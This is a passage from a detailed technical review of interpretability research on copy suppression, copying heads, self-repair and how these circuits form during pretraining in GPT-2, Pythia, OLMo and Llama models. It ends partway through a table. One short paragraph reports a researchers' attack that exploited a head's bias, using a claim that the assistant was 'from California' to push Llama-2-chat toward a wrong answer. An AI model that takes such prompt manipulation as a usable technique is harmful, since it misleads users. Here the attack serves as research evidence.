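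As a baseline, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with queries made from input embeddings. For L10H7, the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row was 1 with unembedding queries and between 64 and 79 with embedding queries, depending on the version of the embedding. For L3H0, one of the duplicate-token heads, the median rank was 2 with embedding queries and about 1,900 with unembedding queries. The test thus distinguishes heads that match predictions from heads that match input tokens, and L10H7 is clearly the first kind. Still, even a rank of 79 is far better than the roughly 25,000 expected by chance in a vocabulary of 50,000, so either the two kinds of vector overlap or L10H7 also matches input tokens a little.

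This analysis uses idealised inputs, and the researchers acknowledge how far these are from real ones. For the predictions that the head helped most, they kept only the part of each query that points along the attended token's unembedding, and attention to that token often dropped a lot. Simplifying the keys in a similar way lowered attention by a median of 0.09, compared with average attention of 0.21. The head's attention therefore also depends on something outside the unembedding direction, and McDougall's group do not know what it represents. It tends to matter in the same cases as the unembedding direction, so it is less likely to serve an unrelated function. The 95.72% describes how the head would attend if predictions were represented only by unembedding vectors, but in the real stream they have other components too.

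### How much of the head copy suppression explains

A head could have the right weights for copy suppression and spend most of its time on something else. To test this, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from L10H7 except the claimed mechanism and measured how much of its effect survived. They restricted the head in two ways:

- The head could act only on tokens from the context that the model was already predicting. At each position they kept the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability and replaced what the head read from all the others with an average.
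- The head could only suppress the token it attended to. They projected what it wrote for each token onto that token's own unembedding vector and kept the result only if it was negative.

In the love and war example, this leaves the part of the head's output that lowers "love" and deletes nearly everything else.

They compared the results using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and $\pi'$ the distribution after an intervention, it is

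$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\sum_i \pi_i\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}.$$

Let $\overline D_{\text{CSPA}}$ be the average divergence when only copy suppression remains (the researchers call this copy suppression-preserving ablation) and $\overline D_{\text{MA}}$ the average when the head's direct effect is replaced by its mean. Then

$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline D_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline D_{\text{MA}}}.$$

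The score is 100% if the stripped-down head leaves the model's output unchanged and 0% if it does no better than the mean. L10H7 scored 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where it matters most.

Restricting only which tokens the head may act on kept 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it may write kept 81.1%. Most of the missing quarter therefore comes from what the head writes. Part of it is probably suppression of related words, because the projection keeps the effect on "prisons" but removes most of the effect on "prison". The rest could be suppression of tokens outside the top 5%, or other functions that nobody has described.

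The 76.9% score is hard to read as the share of the head that is understood, because many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50%, although L10H7 scored highest. A head with a different job therefore doesn't score zero. The score also depends on the metric. KL divergence barely changes when the model alters the probability of an already improbable token, and the procedure discards just those changes. When the researchers measured changes in loss instead, copy suppression recovered 82% of the head's net benefit but only 45% of the absolute changes, which count harm as well as help. L10H7 improves predictions on average, but it worsens almost as many as it improves.

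L10H7's effect on the model's confidence is less clear. McDougall and colleagues report that the head lowers their measure of overconfidence, but also that removing its direct effect changes the model from net overconfident to net underconfident. These two statements conflict. Their entropy measurements show more clearly that L10H7 spreads probability over more tokens, whereas most heads concentrate it.

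The procedure also leaves the head's real attention weights in place for the tokens it keeps, so it doesn't test what determines how strongly the head attends. To test that, the researchers recomputed the attention using only the part of the stream that points along each token's unembedding, which recovered only 25% of the effect. Recovery rose to 61% when they also counted related words as predictions of the token and fitted a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary. A uniform rule would use one scale for all tokens. Because the two changes were made together, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the fitted numbers, but the increase is a reason to doubt that L10H7's attention treats all tokens evenly.

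### Names, random strings and other models

Olsson and colleagues had earlier noticed anti-induction heads, which attend to B on a repeated string "A B … A" and lower its logit, the opposite of what induction heads do. Copy suppression would produce this behaviour on its own, because induction heads predict B and a suppressing head then lowers the logit of the predicted token. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on repeated random tokens and on the IOI task. Among heads that suppressed on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and the paper's 2023 version reports that L10H7 scored highest of all heads on both. These results are good evidence that copy suppression is not limited to one kind of text.

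There is less evidence from other models. McDougall and colleagues ran the attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two that stood out were among the three heads that most reduced the model's preference for the correct name in IOI. They also found weaker suppressing heads in Pythia models, which have separate input and output embeddings and were trained without dropout. Copy suppression therefore doesn't depend on GPT-2's shared embeddings or its use of dropout.

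The 2024 conference version adds Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models also have suppressing heads, but the heads' direct effects on the logits are much smaller. Some suppress tokens in ordinary text but not in repeated random strings. On the IOI task, the Llama-2 heads did not divide into positive and negative ones. McDougall and colleagues suggest that larger models spread suppression over more heads, but say they have no mechanistic account of it outside GPT-2 Small.

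*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) later used the same OV and QK tests to find suppressing heads in six Pythia models. On IOI prompts, the heads found in the 410-million-parameter model together reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the lead that remained. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 0.2 logits, or 5%. Because these are totals, they should account for suppression being spread across more heads in the larger model, so the decline looks real, at least for this task. The tests could still miss many very weak heads.

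A negative diagonal in a head's OV table shows that the head lowers the tokens it attends to, but separate evidence is needed to show that it is responding to an earlier prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy suppression in small transformers trained to sort lists. There the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and can't read its output, so it can't be correcting the copying head's prediction. It also makes the model slightly more confident, whereas L10H7 spreads probability out.

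### Ignoring a token and obeying an instruction

Researchers also use "suppression" and "inhibition" for mechanisms that never lower a logit directly. One example is the IOI circuit's four S-inhibition heads (layer.head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). At the end of the sentence, these heads give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". Their output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend to "Mary" instead. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in this output, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. Both had an effect, but the position signal had the larger effect.

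The S-inhibition heads could lower the probability of "John" by making the name movers copy "Mary", without any component directly lowering the logit for "John". L10H7 would have to lower that logit directly. The position signal works for almost any name, but this is not evidence about the diagonal of an OV table.

How a model uses repetition also depends on the task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares IOI with a task about coloured objects. In IOI, the inhibition heads use the repetition to signal which token the mover heads should ignore. In the coloured-objects task, a different group of heads uses the repetition to signal which token the mover heads should copy. Detecting a repeated token is therefore a separate operation from suppressing it, even if detection often leads to suppression.

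*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023; not the group that studied IOI) examined a different kind of suppression, in which the prompt forbids a word. Llama-2 chat models were asked to complete a factual statement without using a particular word. Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one. Most of the analysis concerns Llama-2-7b-chat, in which 35 of the 1,057 components (28 attention heads and 7 MLP blocks) were enough to reproduce the full effect. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat models needed 36 and 34 components.

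These components have little in common beyond their effect. The most important head gave the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention on average, while another of the 28 gave it 0.04%. The researchers could not fully work out what determined where even one of the heads attended. One head was not content-independent, because it favoured the word "California" whether or not that word was forbidden. The researchers used this preference to build an attack. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model named California as the state of the Golden Gate Bridge with 96.3% probability. When they told the model that it was an assistant "from California", the probability fell to 17.7%.

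*Forbidden Facts* includes some evidence from weights. For each head, the researchers measured how much attending to a token raises or lowers that token relative to others, averaged over the vocabulary. The ten most important heads averaged −1.22 and the remaining heads 0.12. But we can't tell from an average how many tokens follow the rule, and there is no matching analysis of attention. Researchers have token-by-token evidence from the weights on both where a head attends and what it writes only for direct copy suppression, and chiefly for L10H7. The chat models also had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so their behaviour can't show what pretraining does alone.

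### Why removing one head can mislead

Copy suppression can cause ablation experiments to underestimate how much a copying head contributes. Suppose a name mover adds 3 logits to "Mary" and a suppressing head, reacting to that prediction, subtracts 1. If a researcher removes the name mover, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, so their combined contribution falls from 2 logits to 0. The measured effect is 2 logits, although the name mover contributed 3. Researchers call it self-repair when later components change in a way that makes up for part of what was removed.

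McDougall and colleagues measured it on IOI in GPT-2 Small by removing the three main name movers. For each later component $c$, they compared its contribution to the right name's lead before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$), and computed its share of the repair as

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}.$$

L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, together accounted for 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced only the input these two heads receive from the name movers, using input from sentences with other names. Both heads then attended about equally to the two names in the sentence, which supports the idea that they react to the name movers' prediction.

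Backup heads also contribute to the repair, but they do so by copying names. They attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it. Once the name movers are gone, they attend to it more and copy it. This added copying and the other heads' reduced suppression are indistinguishable from the output alone.

Suppressing heads also compensate for one another. L10H7 weakens the prediction of a token before L11H10 responds to it, so L11H10 suppresses the token more when L10H7 is removed. The effect of removing L10H7 alone therefore understates how much suppression the model does.

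Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on general text in several model families. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overshot, so removing a head that had supported the right token raised that token's logit. They attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what the other components have written, even if their outputs don't change. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

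Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested how later components respond when an earlier component's signal is weakened in steps instead of deleted. If a later component switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it opposes the signal all the time, its contribution should change in a straight line. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven moved against the signal.

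This fits L10H7 well, since that head subtracts from the right name even in the intact model. It is less decisive about self-repair in general, because a backup head that attends less to a name as the name movers predict it more strongly would also produce a line with a negative slope. Most of the paper's other evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, whereas Rushing and Nanda sampled general text.

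Ablating heads one at a time can miss heads that matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of removing each one. In that ranking, one of the eight known backup heads outranked a randomly chosen other head only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the method accounted for how much each head's importance grew after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94%.

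The size of the error also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues removed enough copying heads to cut the correct name's lead by 0.5 logits before any compensation. Pythia-410M compensated for slightly more than the full loss, while in Pythia-12B about 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output. Most published ablations of single copying heads use small models, including the ablations in which GPT-2 Small copied slightly better without its top induction head. In such models, a small drop is the weakest evidence that a head does little.

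## When do these heads appear during pretraining?

Researchers have found copying heads in three families of base models, GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo, and suppressing heads in at least GPT-2 and Pythia. Neither kind of head therefore needs instruction tuning or reinforcement learning to form. We can't tell from the finished models alone when the heads formed, in what order, or whether the heads present at the end are the ones that formed first, but we can find out from checkpoints saved during pretraining.

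Pythia is the most useful model family for studying when these heads appear. Its developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained weights, ten more up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run covers 300 billion.

### The first few billion tokens

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four kinds of attention head through these checkpoints in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task, then scored the heads inside it. The tasks included IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer a number above 32. Successor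 heads help with this task. When one attends to "Thursday", for example, it raises the logit of "Friday".

| Kind of head | Score | When the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Average attention, on a repeated sequence, to the token that followed the current one last time | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Share of numbers, weekdays and months for which the head's weights raise the next item more than any other item tested | Around the same time |
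| Name mover | Share of names that come out among the top five tokens after passing through the head's OV circuit | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy suppression | Share of the head's effect that survives when only copy suppression remains | Over a similar period, at speeds that vary between models |

On Pythia's schedule, 2 to 8 billion tokens is roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000, within the first 3% of training. The models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the larger 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it only about as fast as the 160-million-parameter one.

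The heads appeared as the models learned the tasks, or just before. Some of this match in timing may come from the method, because Tigges and colleagues scored only heads in a task's circuit, and they note that a circuit found before a model can do the task means little. They could have missed a head that already copied names but did not yet affect the answer. They also rescaled the scores across checkpoints, so the curves show when a behaviour rises but not how strong it is.

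The date for copy suppression is the least certain of the four because many late heads in GPT-2 Small score well on the same measure. Tigges and colleagues also set the threshold for a copy suppressor at only 10% in their detailed analysis of IOI. The scores for name movers and successor heads are easier to interpret, but they cover only names and short lists of ordered words. They show when a rule for names or weekdays appears, which may be before or after any rule for the whole vocabulary.

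The suppressing heads in Pythia help with IOI, unlike those in GPT-2 Small. Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already strongly predicts both names when these heads act, and that the heads mostly lower the prediction of the name that occurs twice. A Pythia model that has learned to copy names but not yet to suppress them should therefore do badly on IOI, and Pythia does so for a short time during pretraining.

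### Copying comes first and does harm

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin measured how often a model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one. Guessing would score 50%. Pythia-160M starts near 50%, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later gets nearly every prompt right. The correct name's logit is on average 0.753 below the repeated name's at step 2,000 and 3.790 above it by the end of training.

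The dip does not appear in the model's loss on ordinary text, which falls throughout this period. On a fixed sample of the Pile, the corpus Pythia was trained on, the loss falls from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

The dip is in the model's preference between two names. At the low point, the model gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on 98.67% of prompts its most likely next token is neither name.

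To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one head at a time in Pythia-160M and kept the 21 of 144 heads whose replacement helped the correct name. They fixed this set before testing it on new prompts. In the test, they replaced each head's output at the end of the sentence with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. Those prompts used different names and sentence templates, so the replacement was not tied to any particular competing name. The replacement raised the correct name's logit by 0.804 relative to the repeated name's.

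To test whether any similar group of heads would have the same effect, the researchers built 200 comparison sets from other heads in the same layers, matched for attention to the names, output strength and several other properties. On the prompts used for this comparison, replacing the selected heads shifted the output toward the correct name by 1.092 logits, while replacing a comparison set shifted it that way by at most 0.056 logits.

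The results so far show that the heads do harm, but not that they copy. To test for copying, the researchers substituted another name in what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, and changed nothing else. In Pythia-160M, the original name lost 2.025 logits and the substituted name gained 2.257, so the heads copy whichever name they are given. This is close to the relabelling test for names because the gain and loss are similar in size, but both are averages, and individual names could still differ a lot.

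The early model seems to copy each mention of a name, which favors the name that appears twice, rather than detecting the repetition and adding a bonus for it. With such a bonus, two mentions should raise the name's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. In Pythia-160M, they raised it by 1.052 less than that sum.

To find what ends the dip, Dahiya and Blondin picked the head in the finished model whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name, then traced it back through the checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, this head is L8H9. At the low point of the dip, it gives less than 0.01 of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and hardly affects that name's logit. By step 3,000, when accuracy is recovering, its attention to the second mention has reached 0.849. At the end of training, that figure is 0.934, and the head writes a vector that strongly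 lowers the repeated name's logit.

They then copied the finished head's weights into the same head at the low point and left every other weight alone. The correct name went from trailing by 0.753 logits to leading by 0.849, which is 35% of the distance to the finished model. The results for three model sizes were:

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
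| Accuracy at that step | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Gain for correct name when copying heads are replaced (logits) | 0.804 | 0.285 | 0.381 |
| Suppressing head's attention to second mention, low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Same, end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Share of gap closed by transplanted weights | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy after transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

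Importing mature weights doesn't help in general. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads at once produced changes ranging from 5% in the wrong direction to 11% in the right one. Training must also have changed both what L8H9 does and how strongly it does it, because multiplying the early head's output by sixteen raised accuracy only to 36.3%.

A single head accounts for only part of the recovery. In Pythia-410M, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9% to 88.1%. Replacing L8H9's output in the fully trained 160M model reduced the correct name's lead by 2.66 logits, but accuracy was still 78%.

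L8H9 suppresses the name it attends to, which is half of copy suppression. The other half is attending to the name because earlier layers predict it, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small, and none of these experiments shows that L8H9 does this. There is some evidence that it responds to repetition. When the researchers replaced the output of the first MLP block with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, L8H9's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. L8H9 may both act as an S-inhibition head and suppress the name directly.

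### How far the pattern extends

The dip also appeared in nine other 160M Pythia runs: three with a different random seed, three with the data in a different order and three with different starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, with lows ranging from 14.7% to 36.3%. Dahiya and Blondin checked only the behaviour of these models, so we don't know whether copying heads caused the dip in each.

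The dip also appeared with new names, new templates and two-token names. It was deeper on 34 hand-written sentences with varied grammar, where Pythia-160M preferred the correct name only 3% of the time. Larger Pythia models have the same dip. At step 2,000, accuracy was 32.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 42.0% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

For other model families, the researchers used coarser interventions. One replaces the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name with the state from a matching prompt that has no repetition. In Pythia-160M, this helps the correct name by 0.953 logits at the low point but hurts it by 4.123 logits at the end of training, when the model depends on the information at that position.

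OLMo-1B shows the same reversal, but the early effect is very small. After 4 billion training tokens, when the model's accuracy was 43.7%, the intervention helped by 0.045 logits, which is statistically distinguishable from zero. At the end of training, the intervention hurt by 5.137 logits. The experiment doesn't identify any copying or suppressing heads.

The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. Researchers at Stanford trained two GPT-2 Small models from scratch and released their checkpoints. At step 1,500, both models preferred the repeated name. Replacing the output of the first MLP block with its output on a prompt without repetition shifted the prediction toward the correct name by 1.123 logits in one model and 1.472 in the other. Replacing the head that would later become the main suppressor changed almost nothing. By the end of training, replacing that head shifted the prediction away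 from the correct name by 1.928 and 1.506 logits. The order of events was the same in both models, although the main suppressor was L10H10 in one and L10H7 in the other. The early harm to the correct name comes from something sensitive to repetition, probably copying, but Dahiya and Blondin did not isolate copying heads in either model.

A related reversal appears in the Greater-Than task. At step 1,000, replacing the model's state at the last two digits of the starting year with the state from a prompt with a different year improved the score slightly in all three main Pythia models, by between 0.082 and 0.319. At the end of training, the same replacement reduced the score by about 0.7. Information can evidently mislead a model early in training and help it later, but this experiment doesn't tie the reversal to copying or suppression. The 410M model was already above chance at the early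 checkpoint, so a reversal can happen without a dip. A similar test on subject–verb agreement found no reversal.

Two small eight-layer models that Dahiya and Blondin trained on ordinary web text alone fit least well with the idea that next-token training reliably produces both kinds of head. In both, the correct name fell behind by as much as 0.26 logits. One model ended with the correct name 0.141 logits ahead and the other with it 0.231 behind. Disrupting the state at the second mention helped the correct name at 110 of the 111 checkpoints they tested. Both models went through the early harmful phase without the strong recovery seen in Pythia. They may have been too small or trained too briefly, but pretraining alone did not guarantee effective suppression.

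These results all concern personal names, mostly in sentences built from templates. The researchers did not measure L8H9's effect across the vocabulary at any checkpoint, so we can't tell whether it would also suppress "Adobe" when it starts to suppress "John", around step 3,000. We also don't know whether it comes to suppress other words one by one or all at once. Knowing this would help show whether the model is learning one rule or many associations.

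The timing is also imprecise, because the public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. A separately trained 160M model has checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. In that model, copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, while a set of 15 suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. The copying result is weaker in this model, however, because replacing the selected heads helped the correct name by 0.319 logits, barely more than the 0.316 from the best of 200 comparison sets.

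### The heads change while the behaviour stays

A head can lose its function later in pretraining. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found that L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped functioning as one at 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its function towards the end of training, just as L11H0 was becoming a stronger successor head. Performance on the tasks held steady despite these changes.

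To check whether the method of solving IOI had also changed, they measured how much of the effect at each stage of the circuit came from the expected kinds of head. Name movers and copy suppressors together accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer throughout, and the expected heads at earlier stages generally accounted for more than 50%. The overall method therefore seems stable, although heads outside these categories contributed a good part of the effect at each stage.

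Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for the same kind of change in induction heads. He compared Pythia-1B with OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. He tested the heads on random strings containing one "A B … A" pattern, and counted a head as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times as much attention as it gave a typical other position. The random tokens came from about a fifth of the vocabulary, mostly the more common tokens, so the test may miss changes in how heads treat rare ones.

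At least three heads passed this test by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia-1B, 23 billion in OLMo-1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. They may have appeared earlier, because the checkpoints in the study are far apart and the first public one for OLMoE is at 20 billion tokens. In a separate measurement of Pythia-1B at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, a head already gave B 125 times the baseline attention. This agrees well with the date from Tigges and colleagues.

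The heads that passed first were often not the ones that passed at the end. Xu divided the number of heads in both groups by the number in at least one. With a threshold of 50, this ratio was 0.33 for Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

Similar overlaps came from different changes during training. OLMo-1B's final group has three heads and no early head dropped out, so an overlap of a third means that one head came first and two joined later. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads gave B 165 and 156 times the baseline attention, but these figures fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In Pythia-1B, one of the two strongest early heads declined to the threshold, while another head, initially below it, rose to 113. With groups this small, a single head changes the overlap a lot, and Xu had only one training run of each model.

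Whether a declining head still matters depends on what it becomes. Some become attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Three of Pythia-1B's early induction heads became sinks. Removing them when they first formed lowered accuracy on the random strings by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it. Xu found no head that stopped being a sink after becoming one.

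Other declining heads become duplicate-token heads. In OLMoE, L6H1 went from 156 times the baseline attention on B to no preference for it, but removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Removing L3H15, a head in the same model that never qualified as an induction head, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. This fits the second route to induction that Olsson and colleagues described in GPT-2, which depends on an earlier head of this kind. Measuring attention to B misses such heads. The drops are large compared with the models' accuracy on this test, which was only about 4 to 5% at the end of training, but such low accuracy also makes them noisy. Xu therefore compared each removal with removing random heads from the same layers.

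This turnover complicates the claim that suppression comes after copying. Dahiya and Blondin chose their suppressing heads from finished models and traced them back through training, so they would have missed a head that suppressed names early on and later lost that role. The low accuracy at step 2,000 suggests that any such head was too weak to outweigh the copying heads. Copying heads also changed roles in Pythia-160M, where the set that did harm at the low point later became helpful.

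The heads that make up a circuit can also change during training when the circuit neither copies nor suppresses tokens. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models predict "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. This circuit depends on content, because the correct verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. Pythia-1B got 99.0% of the test pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Two attention heads controlled the choice of verb early in training, and a third controlled it later.

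The individual neurons that detected the subject's number changed less than the heads that carried this information to the verb. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by importance and counted how many they needed to control at least half of the behaviour. In Pythia-1B, the 21 neurons needed at step 18,000 were all among the 42 needed at step 8,000, and 18 of the 21 were still in the set at the end of training. Many of these neurons began to send their information through a different head. Ten runs of Pythia-410M also learned agreement by step 2,000, but the heads that handled it often changed afterwards. Stable performance is therefore poor evidence that a particular head has kept its function, and a token-by-token measurement of one head at one checkpoint applies only to that checkpoint.

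### What later training changes

Later training could still strengthen these heads, change their function or add new ones. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on IOI sentences. The correct name's average lead grew from about 3.5 logits in the original model to 6.32 after one pass through the data and 26.83 after 100 passes.

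The fine-tuned model used the same mechanism as before, but more strongly. Existing name movers distinguished better between the two names, and additional heads began performing functions already present in the circuit. L10H10, originally a backup name mover, became a regular one, and its contribution to the correct name's lead rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits after three passes. When Chhabra and colleagues inserted only the fine-tuned heads' attention patterns into the original model, its performance improved, so part of the improvement from fine-tuning came from where the heads attend.

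The two negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they make the right answer less likely and the training data rewarded that answer every time. This is less surprising if the heads respond to predictions, because stronger name movers would give them more to suppress even if their own weights hadn't changed. We can't tell from this finding how much of the increase came from that response rather than from changes to the heads themselves.

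Chhabra and colleagues also tried to break the circuit. In one altered dataset, every sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared earlier, so copying a name from the context was always wrong. After three passes through this data, the model still ranked "Mary" first on an example about John and Mary, but her logit of 21.70 was only slightly above those of "Elizabeth" (21.40) and "Melissa" (21.34). The name movers had lost their ability to copy the right name, and the model had not developed a new mechanism to block them. In another dataset, the repeated name was always the answer, and again the changes were mainly in heads that already belonged to the circuit. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanisms within a few passes.

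This kind of fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, but on much narrower text. It shows that more training of the same sort can strengthen or disable copying heads, but it is a poor stand-in for the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that chat models go through. An earlier study by Prakash and colleagues (2024) is somewhat closer. According to Chhabra and colleagues, it found that fine-tuning on code, mathematics and instructions enhanced the mechanisms a model already used to keep track of the things a text describes (entity tracking). In both cases, later training mostly built on circuits from pretraining. Neither result shows whether reinforcement learning would do the same, or whether fine-tuning extends a head's rule to more of the vocabulary or only strengthens it for the tokens in the new data.

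## Do the circuits work equally well for every token?

Base models can copy tokens in orders that almost certainly never occurred in their training text, but they copy common tokens more reliably than rare ones. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) showed both with the Pythia models and used the results to challenge two accounts of in-context learning. The first, which they attribute to Elhage's and Olsson's groups, is that the model runs a symbolic algorithm that completes "A B … A" with B whatever the tokens are. The second, which they attribute to Golchin and colleagues (2024), is that the model mostly reproduces what it memorised in training.

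Neither view fits the group it is attributed to very well. Niu and colleagues quote Olsson's group as saying that models complete the pattern "regardless of what A and B are". But Olsson's group also wrote that induction heads only "largely decouple" A from B, and Elhage's group claimed copying only on average. Niu and colleagues present the new results in their introduction as a refutation of claims by Golchin's group, but later call the results consistent with those claims. The two camps probably disagree less than this framing suggests, though the question about rare tokens doesn't depend on who held which view.

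### Copying random tokens

In the literal sequence copying test, the model reads a random prefix, a target token, a random gap and then the prefix again, and has to predict the target. For example, after "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node", the right answer is "struction". Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples per setting, normally with common whole words from the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts. They counted an answer as correct only if the target was the most likely token in the vocabulary.

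Every Pythia model from 410 million to 12 billion parameters scored at least 98.6% when the prefix and gap were ten tokens each. Pythia-160M scored 51.8%, and the three smaller models scored below 5%. Recall of training text can't explain the high scores.

A harder version of the test inserts different random filler into each copy of the pattern, so that only the token just before the target still matches directly. With ten tokens of filler, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7% in Pythia-12B and from 98.4% to 45.2% in Pythia-410M. Niu's group treats this drop as evidence against a symbolic algorithm. It is evidence against at least the simplest one, in which a head matches only the current token, because that head would still find the right place despite the filler. Copying seems to depend partly on longer matches, as Scherlis's measurements of a two-layer model also suggested.

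But a fully content-independent circuit could show the same drop, because relabelling all the tokens would not move the filler. The drop is therefore not evidence that content matters.

### Rare tokens

Token frequency is more directly relevant to content independence. Counting every token in a web-scale corpus takes a lot of computation, so Niu and colleagues used a token's number in the vocabulary as a stand-in for its frequency. Pythia's tokeniser builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pieces of text, so low-numbered tokens tend to be more common. They divided the vocabulary into blocks of 1,000 tokens and made each copying prompt from tokens in a single block.

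Accuracy fell as token numbers rose, with a correlation of about −0.70 in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, and −0.76 in Pythia-12B. Llama models showed the same trend. But accuracy was higher on whole words from the Brown corpus than on any block of the vocabulary, including the one with the lowest numbers, so the kind of token seems to matter as well as its frequency. The blocks contain word fragments and other odd tokens, which may not be spread evenly across them.

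The difference appears as soon as models begin to copy. Pythia-12B could hardly copy up to step 512. At step 1,000 it sometimes copied, mainly common tokens, and between steps 2,000 and 4,000 the rarer tokens largely caught up. Across the models with at least 410 million parameters, the strength of the correlation fell from about 0.95 near step 1,000 to about 0.7 by step 20,000, then stayed there. The remaining gap was similar across model sizes. Niu's group conclude that neither more training nor larger models would close it, but they are extrapolating from models of at most 12 billion parameters.

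This spread from common to rare tokens could mean that the model learns one association after another, but a general copying head would produce the same pattern. Such a head can't copy a token properly until the model has learned a distinct vector for that token, and the model has fewer chances to learn one when the token is rare.

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning combines general pattern matching with dependence on token statistics, and is neither memorisation nor an independent symbolic algorithm. This is a fair description of the models' behaviour, but it doesn't imply that the copying heads themselves treat tokens unequally.

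Suppose the copying heads add exactly 10 to the logit of whichever token they copy. The rest of the model gives a common target a logit of 0 and a rare one −6, because rare tokens are seldom the right answer. The strongest competing token has a logit of 7. Copying raises the common target to 10, above the competitor, but raises the rare target only to 4. The model therefore copies common tokens better, even though these heads meet the exact definition of content independence.

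### Common and rare words use mostly the same heads

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether models use different circuits for common and rare tokens. The study comes from the same laboratory as the earlier one and shares several of its authors, so it isn't an independent replication, but its controls are much tighter. The researchers counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, then sorted lowercase whole words into four frequency bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths in every band.

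Their main prompts have 21 tokens: a five-word prefix, the target, ten other words and the prefix again. With these controls, frequency made little difference to accuracy except in Pythia-70M, the smallest of the five models tested. A supplementary experiment used prompts of four different words followed by the first two again, and the model had to predict the third. Frequency made a larger difference there in the other four models.

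| Model | Long prompt, rarest band | Long prompt, most common band | Short prompt, rarest band | Short prompt, most common band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.1% | 67.0% | 12.6% | 15.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.9% | 96.9% | 43.4% | 55.7% |
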